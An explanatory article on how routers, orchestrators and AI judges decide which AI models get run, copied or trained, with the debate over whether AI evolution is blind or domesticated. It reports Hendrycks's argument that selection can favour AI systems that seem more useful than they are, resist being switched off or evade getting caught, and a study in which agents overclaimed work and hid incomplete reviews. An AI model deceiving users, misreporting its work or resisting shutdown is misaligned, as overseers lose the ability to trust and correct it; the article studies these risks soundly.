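# AI systems choosing which AI systems get run, copied or trained

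## What it means for AI systems to be selected, and who selects them

Some AI models gain users, copies and successors, while others fall out of service. Selection is whatever determines which models end up in each group. For most of the field's history, people made these choices. Buyers chose suppliers, and developers chose which models to release, improve and retire. People still hold the right to make these decisions, but AI systems now make many of them in practice. They pick the model that answers a question, start other AI systems as helpers, recommend AI products, grade models' work and help build new models.

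Computer scientists measure which models these automated choosers favour. Philosophers and biologists debate the more general question of whether AI systems undergo something like evolution and, if they do, whether it is closer to evolution in the wild or to dog breeding.

### One request and the choices along its way

A hypothetical example shows where AI systems get selected. An employee of an insurance company asks the firm's AI assistant for a program that sorts incoming claims. A router, software that decides which of several models answers a request, sends the employee's request to a mid-priced model. That model works as an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits a task and starts other agents, called subagents, to do the parts. It starts four subagents and chooses the model each will run on. When the program is finished, an AI judge (a language model that scores the output of other models)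 gives it eight points out of ten. With the insurer's permission, the developer of the mid-priced model keeps all exchanges that score seven or more and trains its next model on them.

| Step | What settled the outcome | What a person had signed |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches a model | The router's estimate of difficulty and cost | The IT manager approved a list of models and a price ceiling |
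| Four subagents start | The orchestrator's choice of models | An engineer allowed up to ten subagents and named no models |
| The program gets its score | The judge's reading of a scoring guide | A researcher wrote the guide and tried it on 200 samples |
| The exchange enters the training data | The score, against a cut-off of seven | A team leader approved the cut-off and the training run |

People signed off four times, each time on a rule or a budget, and nobody reviewed any individual choice. Economists would say these people had formal authority, the right to decide, and would ask how much real authority they had.

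The middle column lists the selectors. A selector is whatever makes the choice in practice, whether a person, a rule or an AI system. The judge is the selector in the last row too. That row also has a rule, a cut-off of seven, but the judge's scores determine what passes it.

### Lineages, dispositions and fitness

A selector that favours one model usually favours related models too, because developers release models in series, customers adapt them, and much of a model's character carries over. A lineage is a model together with the copies, fine-tuned versions and successors that derive from it (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). The boundaries between lineages are blurry because companies borrow from one another, and a model that learned from a rival's output belongs, in a sense, to two lineages.

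A disposition is a stable tendency of a model, such as a value, a preference or a habit of flattering the user. It is distinct from an ability, such as writing correct code, which concerns how well the model does a task. The term applies whether or not the model feels or wants anything.

A lineage's fitness is the factor by which its share of runs, copies or successors changes from one period to the next. A lineage that accounts for 20% of this year's new models and 30% of next year's has a fitness of 1.5. Because fitness depends on share, a lineage that doubles its runs while everyone else triples theirs has a fitness below one. Biologists' models work the same way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which selection multiplies each type's share by its reproduction rate divided by the population's average rate.

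Dispositions can spread without anyone choosing them. Suppose a model writes the best code on the market and also flatters its users. Buyers who care only about the code will spread the flattery as well. This is hitchhiking, in which a disposition spreads only because it belongs to a capable model. The flattery is hitchhiking if the selector would still have picked the same model without it.

In the technical appendix of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses a similar test. Following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, he requires that a trait both accompany success in spreading and help cause it. The Price equation, the standard formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, counts traits that cause success and traits that only accompany it, so a rising average does not by itself show which kind a trait is.

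### Runs, copies and successors

A model can gain from a selector in three ways, and they differ in what they leave behind.

The router in the example chose which model to run. In a run, a computer feeds a request through the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, and returns an answer. Running a model, even a billion times, does not change its weights or produce a new model.

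A copy is an additional set of weights that somebody can keep, run and alter independently. A hobbyist who downloads an openly published model makes one, and so does a law firm that has a version fine-tuned for contracts. A provider that loads the same weights onto a thousand more machines to meet demand is literally copying them, but those instances are shut down when demand falls, so it makes more sense to count them as runs.

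An older model can influence its successor in several ways. Its weights can be the starting point for the new model, its answers can serve as training data, the scores it gives can be the reward that training maximises, and its code can be part of the training software. Hendrycks points out that even developers who train from scratch reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, so the new model resembles the old.

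A lineage of AI systems reproduces only when a system is copied or a successor is trained. Running a system more often makes its lineage grow, as an empire does, and Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), place growth without clear reproduction among the marginal cases of evolution. Runs still matter because they support copying and training. They bring in revenue that pays for the computing power behind the next model, and they leave records that the developer can train on where its customers allow it.

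The income and data from a model's use do not always go into its successors. Its developer may spend the income on a different line of models, or promise customers never to train on their data. A model that the public never uses may also write much of the code for its developer's next release. A selector's influence on later models therefore depends a good deal on where in the process it makes its choices. A router's choice of model affects the next generation indirectly and unreliably, whereas a judge whose scores are used in training affects it directly.

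### Wild or domesticated

The subject grew out of a dispute over whether any of this counts as evolution. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. The conditions do not mention genes, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers. Chrome spread by adding features that people wanted, Internet Explorer declined, and Microsoft built its replacement on Chrome's underlying technology. AI systems also meet the conditions, since developers build many different ones, each generation borrows from the last, and the more useful ones gain more users.

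Hendrycks worries that usefulness is not the only trait that helps a system spread. Seeming more useful than it is, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence also help. He imagines one company that forbids its agent to break the law and another that only tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, wins more business and attracts imitators. Hendrycks calls the systems this process produces selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

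He also denies that selection by people is a separate and safer kind. He argues that managers who pick a weaker model for its safety lose ground to managers who do not, so competition narrows their choice whatever "nominal power" they hold. He leaves open only how intense the pressure gets, which depends on how fast systems adapt, how many varieties exist and how hard their makers compete.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. Dog breeding meets them too, since breeds vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders wanted those traits and removed aggressive animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only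 for blind selection, where no one chooses with a goal in mind.

Boudry and Friederich take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithful the copying is and whether traits also pass between lineages. The dimension that matters most to them is how much intelligent agents steer the process. Agents can steer by choosing which variations to try or which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think choosing which to keep has the larger effect, because even random variation will yield what the selector wants.

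This leads them to domestication, which biologists usually define by control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if people determine which animals breed, and feral if the animals have regained that control. House cats, which mostly choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. AI systems, they argue, are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs for fighting and an army could breed AI systems for killing.

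Hendrycks could answer that markets reward carelessness whatever anyone intends. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which grew safer over decades of commercial and national competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it is far more general and far more opaque to its own engineers. But opacity alone does not make selection blind. Farmers bred crops for the traits they wanted for centuries without knowing what a gene was, though they occasionally got a poisonous potato.

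Neither side presents measurements of selection among AI systems. Hendrycks's main historical evidence is the move from rule-based programs, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that their makers cannot interpret. This move shows a loss of transparency but is little evidence of selfishness. The aviation record shows that competition can reward safety where failures are public, but someone who buys AI services by the million requests probably sees far fewer of the failures. Both sides agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems came to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision.

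Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They object that the domestication argument assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an openly published model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that selection by many separate people is still breeding, since no central programme produced the medieval crop varieties, and that a variety of tastes makes it less likely that one dangerous type will win everywhere.

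Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that selection can go wrong even under human control, because evaluators can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and a limited set of tests will tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. This applies fairly strongly to the insurer's case, where the judge saw one program only once.

### A breeder that is not a person

The distinctions between domesticated and feral and between breeder and ecosystem both combine the question of whether the selector has foresight with the question of whether it is a person, and the two answers can differ. In the insurer's case, the selectors can weigh reasons, so selection is not blind, but for most of the choices they are not people. The lineage is still hardly feral, because staff at the developer own the machines, start the training run and release the new model.

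A table in *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots into four types by whether people assist with selection and whether they assist with reproduction. In one type, people still help build the robots but no longer help select them. This is similar to AI systems selecting other AI systems, but the table does not distinguish between a selector that thinks and an environment that eliminates unfit robots.

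Boudry and Friederich argue that if advanced AI systems came to direct their own evolution, selection would still be guided by foresight, so there would be no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces. That inference seems right, but it covers only the traits that blind selection favours. By their own account of dogs, the traits that result depend on what the breeders want. If the breeder is an AI system, they depend on the dispositions its training happened to produce, which may not match the wishes of the people who deployed it.

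Who does the selecting depends partly on how closely people have fixed the criteria. Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the better versions become the basis for later ones, as domesticated because people chose the coding tests that determine success. A coding test leaves little to interpretation, since the program either passes or fails. The insurer's judge worked from a written guide, and if the guide asks for "clear and helpful" work, the judge has to decide what both words mean, thousands of times a day.

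If the judge interprets the criteria as the researcher intended, the researcher is still doing the selecting, as a breeder does, and the domestication argument holds. Scattered errors do little harm because they largely cancel out over many choices. A consistent bias does not cancel out. If the judge always scores flattering answers half a point too high, for example, flattery is no longer selected only because it accompanies good code. It now contributes to its own success, though no buyer asked for it and no developer approved it.

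Selection by AI systems has two features that animal breeding lacks. First, the model that scores today's answers may be the ancestor of the model that scores next year's, so a bias in the judge can pass to its successor and be applied again. Second, many firms can rely on the same few judges. Boudry takes reassurance from the number of breeders, but this depends on the breeders being independent of one another, and ten thousand firms that use the same three judges count as only three breeders for this purpose.

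For such leanings to matter on a large scale, AI judgments would have to influence which systems get computing power. Harris's model leaves room for this. In it, AI systems design their descendants while people control fitness, which Harris defines as the computing power that people allocate to each program's descendants. He suggests that people might allocate it by performance on objective tasks or by human judgment, and notes that the mathematics works however they do it. They could also use an AI judge, without giving up their formal control of any machine.

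## Routers: software that picks which model answers

In the insurer's case, the first selector was a router, which sent the employee's request to a mid-priced model. Companies use routers because model prices differ widely. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that Anthropic sold at the time. A million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) cost $1.25 from the small Claude 3 Haiku and $75 from the large Claude 3 Opus. A router can save a company money by sending easy questions to the small model and keeping the large one for hard questions, which the small model answers poorly.

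### One routing decision

Suppose the insurer's router can choose between a strong model and a cheap one. It first turns the request into data it can calculate with. This may be a few features, such as the topic and whether the job needs tools, or an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

Next, the router estimates how likely each candidate model is to give a good answer and what that answer will cost. It has to estimate the cost because providers charge by length, and nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong, 2025) describes a separate model trained to predict the length.

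The router then weighs the two estimates against each other. Atalar and colleagues give each candidate a score:

score = predicted success − w × predicted cost

Suppose a router scores each model by its chance of success minus w times its cost in cents. The strong model has a 90% chance of writing a good claims program and costs 10 cents, while the cheap model has an 80% chance and costs 1 cent. If w is 0.01, the scores are 0.80 and 0.79, and the router picks the strong model. If w is 0.02, the scores are 0.70 and 0.78, and it picks the cheap one. Whoever sets w therefore largely determines how many requests each model receives, without looking at any of the requests.

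Finally, the router can learn from the result. If the program fails its tests, or the employee asks again with another model, the router lowers its estimate for similar requests.

### A threshold between two models

Ong and colleagues reduced the problem to two classes of model and one number. Their router estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer than the weak one, and compares this with a threshold, α:

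- if P(strong model wins, given the request) ≥ α, use the strong model
- otherwise, use the weak model

Raising α saves money because fewer requests go to the strong model. Suppose the strong model costs $10 per thousand requests and the weak one $1. If 30% of requests go to the strong model, the average cost per thousand is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = $3.70, which is 63% less than using the strong model for everything. Each additional percentage point sent to the strong model adds 9 cents per thousand requests.

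Ong and colleagues estimated the probabilities mostly from human votes. They started with 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each pair of models had been compared too few times to learn much from, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score and counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak.

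They then tried four kinds of predictor. One gives more weight to votes on similar past questions, another uses a technique from film recommendation, and the other two are trained classifiers, one small and one with eight billion parameters. On public benchmarks, their routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality, and they also worked on pairs of models not in the training data.

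Researchers measure what a router adds by calculating how much of the quality gap between the weak and the strong model it closes. A router that picks at random needs to send half of all requests to the strong model to close half the gap. In one example, a trained router did it with about 37%. The rest of the saving, compared with sending every request to the strong model, comes from using the cheaper model more often, which a random router also does.

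### Rules, cascades, bandits and language models

A router can also be a fixed rule, such as sending every request that contains the word "code" to a coding model. The software consultancy Thoughtworks included this rule as a joke in a sceptical review of routing products. The rule is crude, but anybody can read it, and the person who wrote it is clearly the selector.

A cascade tries the cheap model first and moves up only if the answer looks bad. At the prices above, with 30% of requests moving up, the average is $1 + 0.3 × $10 = $4.00, because the company pays for the cheap attempt even when the request moves up. The extra 30 cents lets the system decide from an actual answer instead of a prediction, but someone or something has to judge that answer. In AutoMix, a cascade that Ong and colleagues describe, the small model checks its own work before the system considers a larger one. If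 the small model rates its answers too highly, it keeps requests that should have gone to another model.

Cascades can also lose money. Shivam points out in *AI agents are changing how companies choose* that a small model may fail several times before the system moves up to a larger one, and the extra calls can cancel out the saving.

Bandit algorithms take their name from slot machines. A gambler with several machines has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The router of Atalar and colleagues treats each model as a machine and adds a bonus for uncertainty to each model's score, so it tries models it has little data on. After each task, the router updates its estimates only for the models it used, so without the bonus, a good model that did badly at first by chance could go unused indefinitely.

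Their medical example shows why a single ranking of models isn't enough. They asked models to diagnose patients from medical reports, and the best model depended on whether another model had summarised the report first. A specialised medical model was best on the full reports, at 42%, but fell to 38% on the summaries, where a general model from the Llama series was best, at 43%.

The last option is to ask a language model to choose. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TwinRouterBench* on agents, which make many model calls to finish one task. They took successful runs by strong models, substituted cheaper models at individual steps, and ran each task again to see whether it still succeeded. This gave them 970 steps, each labelled with the cheapest tier of models that could handle it.

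Claude Opus 4.6 was then asked to route the steps. It flagged only 7 of the 147 software-repair steps that needed the strongest tier, and as a result it failed every software task. A simple statistical classifier, trained on the labels, gave the best balance of cost and success among the methods compared. Opus was given only one prompt template, and a better one might have helped. Opus 4.6 was also one of the strong models that produced the original runs, so as a router it underestimated how often a model of its own class was necessary, which is the opposite of favouring its own kind.

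### What became of the GPT-5 router

The most widely used router so far was probably the one in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT by default used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

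The launch went badly. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and critics blamed the router for weak answers. According to The Decoder, some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI raised the limits on its reasoning model and let people switch between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

The router also overrode some of those menu choices, for reasonable safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router moved conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. From October 2025 it sent them to an updated fast model instead, even when the user had picked a different non-reasoning model.

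On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. They then got the fast model unless they chose another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* gave the reason as "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. Other paying users kept the automatic mode, but in March 2026 OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu.

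By October 2026, most subscribers used a slider to choose how long the model should think, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The same model, GPT-6 Sol, ran at every level from "Instant" to "Extra High". Some automatic switching remained, mostly as fixed rules. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who used up the weekly allowance of the top model got an older one.

The router matters less for selection than its scale suggests, because all the candidates came from OpenAI. Its choices changed which OpenAI model ran, but the run went to the same family either way. Routers that choose between developers can shift runs from one model family to another.

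### Routers between rival models

The largest recent launch of this kind is NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that NVIDIA released in 2026. It includes several routers. The escalation router starts each conversation on a cheap model and switches to a stronger one if a language model acting as judge finds that the work keeps going wrong. The stage router chooses a model based on an agent's recent actions, sending the next step to the strong model after repeated errors and to the cheap one after steady editing with passing tests. NVIDIA's prefill router predicts how likely each candidate model is to succeed, using the internal activity of a language model as it reads the request.

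Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sells a more ambitious system called Fugu. It builds on TRINITY and the Conductor, two research systems that Sakana's researchers presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. A small trained coordinator assigns models from a pool to the roles of thinker, worker and verifier over several turns, so Fugu is an orchestrator as well as a router.

The table lists figures for these systems and for the automatic router of LiteLLM, whose software lets applications use many models through one interface. Every figure comes from a router's maker or one of its partners.

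| Router and test | Candidate models | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchyard's escalation router, on 145 agent tasks by its partner LangChain | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Opus 4.8 | About 6 points less accurate than a strong model alone | 74% lower |
| Switchyard's staged method, on coding tasks by its partner Cognition | Kimi K2.7, Claude Opus 5 | 50.6%, within 2.8 points of Opus 5 alone | About 28% lower |
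| LiteLLM's router, on 21 tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | 16 solved, the same as Opus 5 alone | 27% lower |
| Fugu Ultra, on the LiveCodeBench coding test | A pool of leading models | 93.2, against scores in the high 80s for models in the pool | Priced by the most expensive model in the pool |

NVIDIA also advertises "frontier-level accuracy" at nearly a third of the cost of Opus 4.8, based on its internal benchmarks. The LangChain result is less flattering, because six points means roughly six more failures per hundred tasks, and whether the savings justify them depends on how serious a failure is. The LiteLLM result is based on only 21 tasks, so one more success or failure would move the score by almost five points.

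The stronger version of Fugu slightly beat Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of longer software work, but the basic version trailed it by ten points. Thoughtworks sensibly concludes that routing can help, and that customers have to test it on their own tasks.

There seems to be no public figure for how much AI traffic routers handle. The closest numbers come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as reported by The Decoder. After GPT-5 launched, the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These are shares of users, not requests, and some subscribers will have picked the reasoning model themselves. The numbers still suggest that an automatic default can change what people use within days, particularly for free users, very few of whom had used a reasoning model before.

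Other evidence shows only that routing is easy to get. Futurum Group's *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* notes that Switchyard already works with OpenRouter, LiteLLM and Kong, three services that sit between applications and models. It is unknown how many of their customers turn it on.

### What can tilt a router

Most routers don't prefer some models over others in any meaningful sense. A classifier with a threshold, for example, has no concept of Anthropic or OpenAI. It can still consistently favour one lineage of models because of how people built it.

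Training labels are one cause. Votes on Chatbot Arena were scarce, so Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, for around $700. GPT-4 had also written one of the two answers in each comparison, and Mixtral, a cheaper model from the French company Mistral, had written the other. Ong and colleagues used the recommended methods for reducing bias in the judge. AI judges often have such biases, and if some remained, the router would have learned to send GPT-4 more work than its answers justified.

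A small bias of this kind can noticeably shift traffic. Suppose the router's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.7, so the strong model gets 30% of requests. If biased labels raise every estimate by 0.05, the strong model gets 35%. The average cost rises from $3.70 to $4.15. The strong model's share of runs grows by a sixth, a fitness of about 1.17 for that period, though neither model has improved. The effect is larger when more requests fall close to the threshold.

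Feedback from users can have a similar effect. The GPT-5 router learned partly from which responses people preferred. If people like an answer for its friendly tone, the model that wrote it may receive more similar requests, even if its answers are no more accurate.

The list of candidates usually matters more than either. In LiteLLM's test, the router was GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that sorted requests by difficulty. The person who set up the test had assigned every difficulty level to a Claude model, so GPT-5.4 mini could not have sent any requests to OpenAI, even if it had a strong bias towards OpenAI. It could only shift work between cheaper and more expensive Claude models.

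A router's default model matters because most requests stay with it. In the LangChain test, the escalation router started with NVIDIA's own Nemotron model and sent only 7% of calls to Opus 4.8. If it had started with another cheap model, that model would presumably have received most of the other 93%. The router's judge decides when to leave the default but doesn't choose the default. Switchyard's classifier also keeps a conversation with the model it first picked, so an early choice can last through a long task.

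Commercial interest can influence all of these settings. NVIDIA launched Switchyard together with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and Futurum Group considers the router the more strategically important of the two. Developers can replace Nemotron with any model, but many people keep the example they are given. OpenAI had a financial reason to send fewer requests to its expensive reasoning model, but the suspicion that it did so to save money is unproven. Sakana charges a single rate based on the top model in the customer's pool, so it would earn more on a request if its coordinator used cheaper models. Nothing suggests that it does this, but customers could not tell, because Sakana does not disclose which models handled a request.

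Language models used as routers can have their own tendencies. In *LLM Routing as Reasoning*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) gave one a list of 25 OpenAI models with the names removed and 34 attributes for each, such as price and speed. When they asked for a cheaper model, every model it recommended was cheaper, but it missed a fifth of those that qualified.

They also ran it 218 times without stating any preference. The neutral answer in that case is to recommend all the models or none. It recommended all 25 in 107 runs. In the other 111 it recommended only some, and eight models came up far more often than the rest. The best predictors of a recommendation were the ability to reason at length, a high output limit, and room for long inputs. These are sensible criteria, but nobody had asked for them, and a company with short, simple requests might not need them.

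The router itself has this leaning. The experiment tested one router with only unnamed OpenAI models, so it cannot show whether language models favour their own developer when they route. It does suggest that developers could get their models run more often by building them with the attributes that such routers favour.

Companies can check for most of these tilts if they keep records. Switchyard logs the model it selected, the reason, the cost and the outcome. A company could also send a small random sample of requests to every candidate model and compare the results with the router's choices. With Fugu, customers can evaluate the final answers but cannot find out which models produced them, so only Sakana could see a tilt towards one lineage.

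## Orchestrators: agents that start other agents

The mid-priced model that received the insurer's request started four subagents to help write the claims program and chose a model for each. Unlike a router, which only assigns existing requests, an orchestrator creates new ones, so it influences how many runs take place as well as which models get them.

### What delegating involves

Delegating means settling five things: whether to start a subagent at all, how many to start, which model each one runs on, what instructions it gets, and when it should stop. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a test of language models as orchestrators, write part of this as a formula. To start subagent i, the orchestrator chooses

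φᵢ = (rᵢ, mᵢ, τᵢ, cᵢ)

where r is the subagent's role, m the model it runs on, τ the tools it may use, and c its instructions and background information. The choice of m determines which model gets the run, and the number of subagents determines how many runs there are to hand out.

An orchestrator's instructions affect how well its choice of model turns out, because a subagent often starts with no knowledge of the conversation so far. In *SearchSwarm*, a system for long web research (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the subagent sees only a written brief and the orchestrator sees only the subagent's final report. Briefs must therefore explain why the subtask matters and what the orchestrator has already ruled out, and reports must cite sources. Without rules like these, an orchestrator has little way to notice that it picked a poor subagent.

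### What the software settles

An orchestrator works inside a program that gives the model its tools and sets limits on them. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that five let one agent start others. These five divide the decisions between model and software in different ways.

OpenAI's Codex CLI leaves the most to the model. It provides tools for starting, messaging, waiting for and closing subagents, and the model decides when to use them. The software limits how many generations of subagents can descend from the main agent, and removes these tools from any agent at that limit. OpenCode lets the model pick from a fixed set of specialists, such as one for planning and one for exploring code, and the software determines what each may do. Google's Gemini CLI limits each subagent's turns and running time, then allows it one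 last turn to report.

Rombaut's sample did not include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic does not publish its source code. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, Claude Code's subagents could not start their own subagents until an update on 9 June 2026, which allowed up to five levels. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that the documented defaults allow three levels below the main agent and twenty subagents running at once across the whole tree, with no limit on spending.

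A limit on how many subagents run at once does not limit the total. If each takes three minutes, a limit of twenty at once still allows 400 in an hour. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) says that Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand "copies of itself" in a single run. These are extra runs of the same weights, so they aren't copies in the sense that matters for reproduction.

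OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the documentation of another agent program, gives a default depth of five and a maximum of five active subagents per agent. If no other limit applied, one main agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents under it. Probably nobody approved that number, which results from two small settings that look harmless separately.

### Subagents usually run on their parent's model

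According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's general-purpose subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that started it. BestHub's *AgentTool Deep Dive* says the software looks for a model first in a setting on the user's computer, then in the orchestrator's call, and then in the written definition of that type of subagent. If none of them specifies a model, the subagent inherits its parent's.

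This default is fairly recent. A copy of Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 shows that a subagent with no model named ran on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Someone working with the larger Opus therefore got Sonnet subagents by default, whereas today the general-purpose subagent would run on Opus. Changing the default moved runs from one Anthropic model to another, although neither model had changed.

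Anthropic makes exceptions for a few small built-in helpers, which always run on Sonnet or on Haiku, its cheapest line. Anthropic says users can also put code exploration on Haiku or force every subagent onto a single model. The names it lists for the model setting are "fable", "opus", "sonnet", "haiku" and "inherit", so in an ordinary installation both the default and the overrides use Claude models. Similarly, Rombaut found three helper models named in Codex CLI's code, for checking risky actions and storing memories, all from OpenAI.

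When subagents inherit the orchestrator's model by default, that model can gain runs without being compared with any other. An orchestrator that delegates often gets more runs of its own model, even if it has no preference for that model. The orchestrator decides how many subagents to start on the model that the company chose as the default.

### How often models delegate unprompted

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) has the best figures on this, though it mainly studies whether agents exaggerate how much work they did. Twelve models did five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking 240 files of mathematical proofs, and each model did each task 20 times. The prompts neither required nor ruled out subagents.

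| Model | Software | Runs that used subagents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 74 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 53 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 45 of 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 44 of 100 |
| Grok-4.6 | Grok Build | 5 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0 of 100 |
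| Three GPT-5.6 models | Codex | 0 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 0 of 40 |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused three of the tasks. Grok used subagents only on the proofs, by far the largest collection, which would have filled about three-quarters of its context window.

Differences in software confound much of this comparison. Smyth and colleagues ran the eight proprietary models in their developers' own programs and the four open-weight models (the two GLM models, Qwen and DeepSeek) in Claude Code. The zeros for GPT-5.6 could therefore come from the models or from the instructions that Codex gives them. The zero for Opus 5 very probably comes from the software. *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents* (Mercer, 2026) describes a user's bug report of 24 July. According to that report, version 2.1.219 of Claude Code tells Opus 5, but no other model, not to start subagents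 unless the user asks. Smyth and colleagues used that version and cite the report.

The six other models that ran in Claude Code make a fairer comparison. Their rates still range from 44% to 74%, and with 100 runs each, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between Sonnet 5 and Qwen could be due to chance. Five review tasks are a narrow basis for judging how a model behaves in general, and Claude Code may contain other instructions aimed at particular models.

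Instructions easily override these habits. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues told six models, including Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, either to use subagents or to do all the work themselves. All 600 runs with the first instruction used at least one subagent, and none of the 600 with the second did. A company can therefore raise or lower the number of runs its model generates by adding a sentence to a prompt, without retraining the model.

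Delegation also improved the work. Agents that had to use subagents reported 70% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, against 50% for agents working alone. Opus 5 went from 70% to 96%, so the instruction that keeps it from delegating may worsen its results on tasks like these. But when reviews remained incomplete, agents were more likely to hide the gap if subagents had done the reading (94% against 81%).

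Developers can also train a model to delegate. Lan and colleagues recorded a model doing research under instructions that encouraged delegation, kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. The model's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, rose from 43.4 to 68.1. However, the base model had no way of managing long contexts, so almost any sensible method might have helped. After this training, the tendency to delegate is part of the weights and can pass to later versions. Delegating directly increases how often models in the lineage are run, so the tendency can spread without accompanying some other useful ability.

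### Choosing a helper from a mixed pool

Inheritance is only a default, and some systems let the orchestrator choose among models from several companies. Sakana's Fugu uses a coordinator trained to make this choice. Gao and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models in the same role, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

All ten orchestrators worked in the same software and chose helpers from the same six smaller models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B, GLM-4.5-Air and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Each helper came with a written description based on public information. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve the task itself, so the test measures how well a model delegates but not how readily it does so. The test had 400 problems of eight kinds, including mathematics, finding the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt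 on a hidden map.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. The weakest orchestrator, Qwen3-30B, scored 25.2, barely more than the best helper working alone (24.4). All the orchestrators had the same six helpers, so the score depended heavily on which model was orchestrating. The scores reflect all of an orchestrator's decisions, not only its choice of helpers.

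In another experiment, Gao and colleagues used records of GPT-5.4's runs to extract workflows, practical tips, and profiles of how each helper had performed on each kind of task. They gave these to GPT-5.4 and tested it on four of the eight kinds of problem. Its score rose on all four, most clearly on long-text writing (48.2 to 54.7) and software failures (10.0 to 16.4). When they removed one component at a time, removing the profiles lowered the score most, by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows. These differences are small, and scores on the tasks they repeated varied by about a point between runs, so the ranking of the three components is uncertain.

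The same material also helped four other orchestrators, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in 14 of 16 comparisons. Models from five companies were therefore choosing helpers using notes drawn from one model's experience. If those notes overrated a helper, all five would tend to use it too much. Selectors of different lineages could come to share a preference in this way, even if their own training had given them different ones.

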